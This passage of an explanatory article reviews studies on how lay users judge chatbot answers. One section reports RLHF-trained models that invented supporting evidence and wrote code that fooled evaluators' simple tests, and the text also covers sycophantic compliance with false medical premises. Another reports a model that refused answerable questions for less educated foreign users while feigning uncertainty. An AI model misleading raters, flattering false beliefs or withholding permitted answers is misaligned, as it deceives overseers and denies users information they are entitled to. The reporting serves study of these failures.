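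A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People responded sensibly to wording, with the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" and the most in those that began "I am sure". But they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones. A developer could therefore make a model seem more reliable just by lengthening its explanations.

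Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For these responses, readers' estimates were closer to the model's accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, probably because people who suspect an answer is wrong still need a better one. Across the exam experiments, those who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing when to doubt an answer may be more useful in medicine, where a doubtful patient can ask a doctor.

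Wording that matches a model's confidence is only as reliable as the confidence itself. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A model that sincerely reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time misleads its readers, even though its words match its confidence. Changing the wording won't fix this error unless developers also correct the underlying estimate.

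### Do warnings help?

Specific warnings make people trust chatbots less, but don't seem to make them surer about when to rely on one. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which 500 US adults read five scripted health conversations with a chatbot. For 116 of them, the only warning was a line at the bottom of the screen, "AI can make mistakes", like those in commercial products. The other 384 first read a set of cards, each describing one risk and giving an example of a bad answer. Some sets covered general risks and others risks specific to health, and some also explained how LLMs work.

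| Average score, 1 to 5 | Generic line only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

Trust fell by a statistically significant amount, and cards about health lowered it more than general cards did. Confidence fell slightly, but that could easily be due to chance. Explaining how LLMs work made no significant difference to trust or confidence. In written comments, many people said they would check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

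The experiment measured trust in AI as a whole, so it can't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers or just more doubtful of every answer.

The effects also depended on what people knew about AI. Among those who saw only the generic line, people with the least knowledge of AI trusted chatbots the most and were the most confident about when to use them. The risk cards reduced trust the most in this low-knowledge group, but increased confidence about when to rely on a chatbot only among the most knowledgeable. The researchers measured knowledge with just two questions and ran many comparisons. The confidence result (p = 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the trust result (p = 0.033) would not.

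### When the AI gives no answer

A model that doesn't know the answer can decline to give one, which is honest by the first standard. How people react may depend on how expert they think they are. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each person chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

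The AI advised one group on every decision but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the middle four. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the option the AI recommended. They counted as experts the roughly one quarter of participants who rated their own financial skills highest.

| Followed later advice | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
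|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts wasn't significant by itself. Participants' reactions depended on how expert they felt rather than how accurate they actually were. Those who called themselves experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes stayed silent. Wolczynski and colleagues think this is why these participants remained willing to listen, but they estimate that it accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the effect.

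The study isolates how people react when the AI stays silent, but it doesn't test silence as a way to avoid bad advice. The AI's advice was always sound, and the researchers withheld it at random, although they had told participants that the AI would speak when its input was likely to help. A real system would stay silent mainly to hold back advice that was probably wrong, which could benefit non-experts even if they followed slightly less of the rest. Each problem also had two good options, so some people who followed the advice gained nothing by switching.

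A bare refusal also leaves a lay user alone with the decision he wanted help making. If a chatbot can't judge the man's calf from a description, it can tell him that this is why he needs an examination today, which is as honest as saying nothing and much more useful.

### How training can reward convincing mistakes

Developers usually train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters can't spot errors, this process can favour answers that merely look right.

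Suppose a share *a* of the chatbot's answers are right, raters approve right answers with probability *t*, and they approve wrong ones with probability *f*. Then:

*approval = a × t + (1 − a) × f*

When raters approve most wrong answers, training on their approval can reward persuasion more than accuracy. If expert raters approve 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, raising a chatbot's accuracy from 50% to 60% raises their approval from 55% to 62%. If lay raters approve 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the same improvement raises their approval only from 85% to 86%. Keeping accuracy at 50% but making the wrong answers persuasive enough that lay raters approve 90% of them raises their approval to 90%.

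Wen, Zhong and colleagues found this effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and to argue for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

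After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output, but that output was hardly more likely to be correct. For questions about the passages, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one training method and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by about 18 percentage points. Although nobody had trained either model to deceive, the question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' simple tests while failing harder ones.

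The models were small and are now old, and three minutes was very little time for a passage of several thousand words. Evaluators with more time would surely have caught more errors. But extra time might not help a lay user with a medical question much, because he may have nothing like the passage to check the answer against. In the skin-disease experiments, fluent explanations made laypeople more likely to accept wrong diagnoses, which suggests that such arguments persuade real users too.

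Users rarely react to a chatbot's mistakes, which limits what developers can learn from their reactions. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an LLM classify 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The LLM found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In one common pattern, which they call "the confidence trap", the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can see whether the code runs.

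Users who gave no sign of noticing a failure may still have noticed it. Many conversations consisted of a single question and answer, so the user had no later message in which to complain. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single questions to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%. They report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers. The fall in the failure rate is more informative, although one of the newer models was also used to judge the answers.

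A model can also win approval by agreeing with users. Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with what a user believes, even when the belief is wrong. Patients often build a belief into their question, as in the title of *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), which evaluates how the framing of patients' questions affects medical answers. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* tested requests based on false premises, such as one to warn people off Tylenol and recommend acetaminophen, which is the same drug. Some models complied every time, even though they could match the two names. Models complied less often when prompts reminded them of the facts and allowed them to refuse. A pharmacist would see at once that the request made no sense, but a patient who made it in earnest would have her mistake confirmed.

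### Do some users get less accurate answers?

In 2024, some models answered the same question less accurately when the user seemed less educated or less fluent in English. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, 1,000 about science and 817 about common misconceptions. They placed a short biography of an invented user before each question.

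The most direct test of education's effect used pairs of biographies with closely matched language and the same hobbies. The table gives each model's accuracy on the science questions.

| User described | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 96.2% | 88.7% | 95.6% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 67.4% | 94.1% |
| American, little education | 96.2% | 74.3% | 91.7% |
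| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 77.0% | 94.8% |
| Iranian, little education | 95.4% | 66.0% | 69.3% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the Iranian user with little education. GPT-4's barely changed in this test, though in other tests it was slightly but significantly lower for less educated users. Llama 3 did worse with any biography than with none, and worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. Because the model is so small, any biography may have distracted it, so its results are weak evidence of a penalty for lack of education.

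Part of the drop in accuracy came from refusals, which the researchers counted separately from wrong answers. Claude declined to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It refused to tell one such user when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, though it told others. In another refusal, it wrote that the question seemed outside the user's life experience and added, "I would not want to guess and possibly mislead you." Claude could have answered correctly, so the uncertainty it expressed wasn't honest.

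Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human ratings may be part of the cause. Raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model could learn to give less accurate answers to users who seem similar to them. Their experiment didn't test this. They also acknowledge that the user biographies they used were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have much the same information about them.

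Evidence from newer models points to smaller gaps, but it mostly concerns other tasks:

- Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open-weight models on writing requests in more and less fluent English. A one-point improvement in an aspect of the request's fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. Misspellings mostly didn't carry over into the replies, but weak organisation and vocabulary did. LLMs wrote the less fluent versions and judged the replies, and the study didn't measure factual accuracy.
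- *RedVox* (2026) found that six of eight speech models gave significantly worse responses to non-native speakers of English on tests of safety and fairness, but for most models the difference was negligible.
- *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that models were worse at detecting medical fake news when the prompt stated the user's demographic group or gave a name. On a set of moral disputes, any such cue lowered accuracy, by up to seven points, which again suggests that extra personal details can distract a model whoever the user is.

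None of these studies repeats the 2024 science test on the leading chatbots of late 2026, so it is unclear whether any of those chatbots still has a gap as large as Claude's. People rarely state their education, so it also matters whether a model reacts to how they write. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares how models respond to stated identity and to dialect.

### Should the answer depend on who is asking?

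There is a good case for adapting answers to the reader. The man with the calf misread a sentence that his doctor understood, and a plainer one would have helped him. HealthBench rewards this. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes a system that looks up medical information and rewrites it in simpler language. In a test on diabetes information, the rewritten text was much easier to read and people still considered it accurate, though lay readers may not notice a missing fact.

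A simpler answer risks leaving out information. A chatbot might omit the 15% to avoid confusing people with figures, or omit the reason for a scan because it is technical. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, compares replies to technical and non-technical versions of the same question. It sensibly accepts plain wording but penalises a reply that drops information the user needs to understand the situation. By that rule, a chatbot may change the vocabulary, the order and the amount of explanation, but the man should still learn how likely a clot is and how soon he needs care.

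Adapting answers to the reader can also be patronising, as Claude's refusals were. A woman with little schooling who has managed her own diabetes for thirty years may know more about insulin than a surgeon. And if a model withholds a fact to avoid confusing her, she can't ask someone else to explain it.

A chatbot often has to guess who is asking. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes how LLMs infer a user's background from small cues in a prompt and change their answers to suit it, which can reinforce stereotypes. Even a fairly accurate model will often be wrong when it guesses that a user belongs to a much smaller group. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 users are health professionals, and a model identifies both professionals and lay users correctly 90% of the time. It will recognise 45 of the professionals but also mistake 95 of the 950 lay users for professionals. About two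 thirds of the answers it writes for professionals would go to lay users.

The two mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A doctor who gets a plain answer loses a few seconds if the answer is complete, but a lay user who gets an answer written for experts may miss the sentence telling him to go to hospital. A general chatbot should therefore probably write for a lay reader unless the user indicates otherwise, and put technical detail after the advice instead of leaving it out. When the reader's background would change the answer, the chatbot can ask about it or state its assumption, so that a user it has misjudged, such as a nurse writing in her second language, can correct it.
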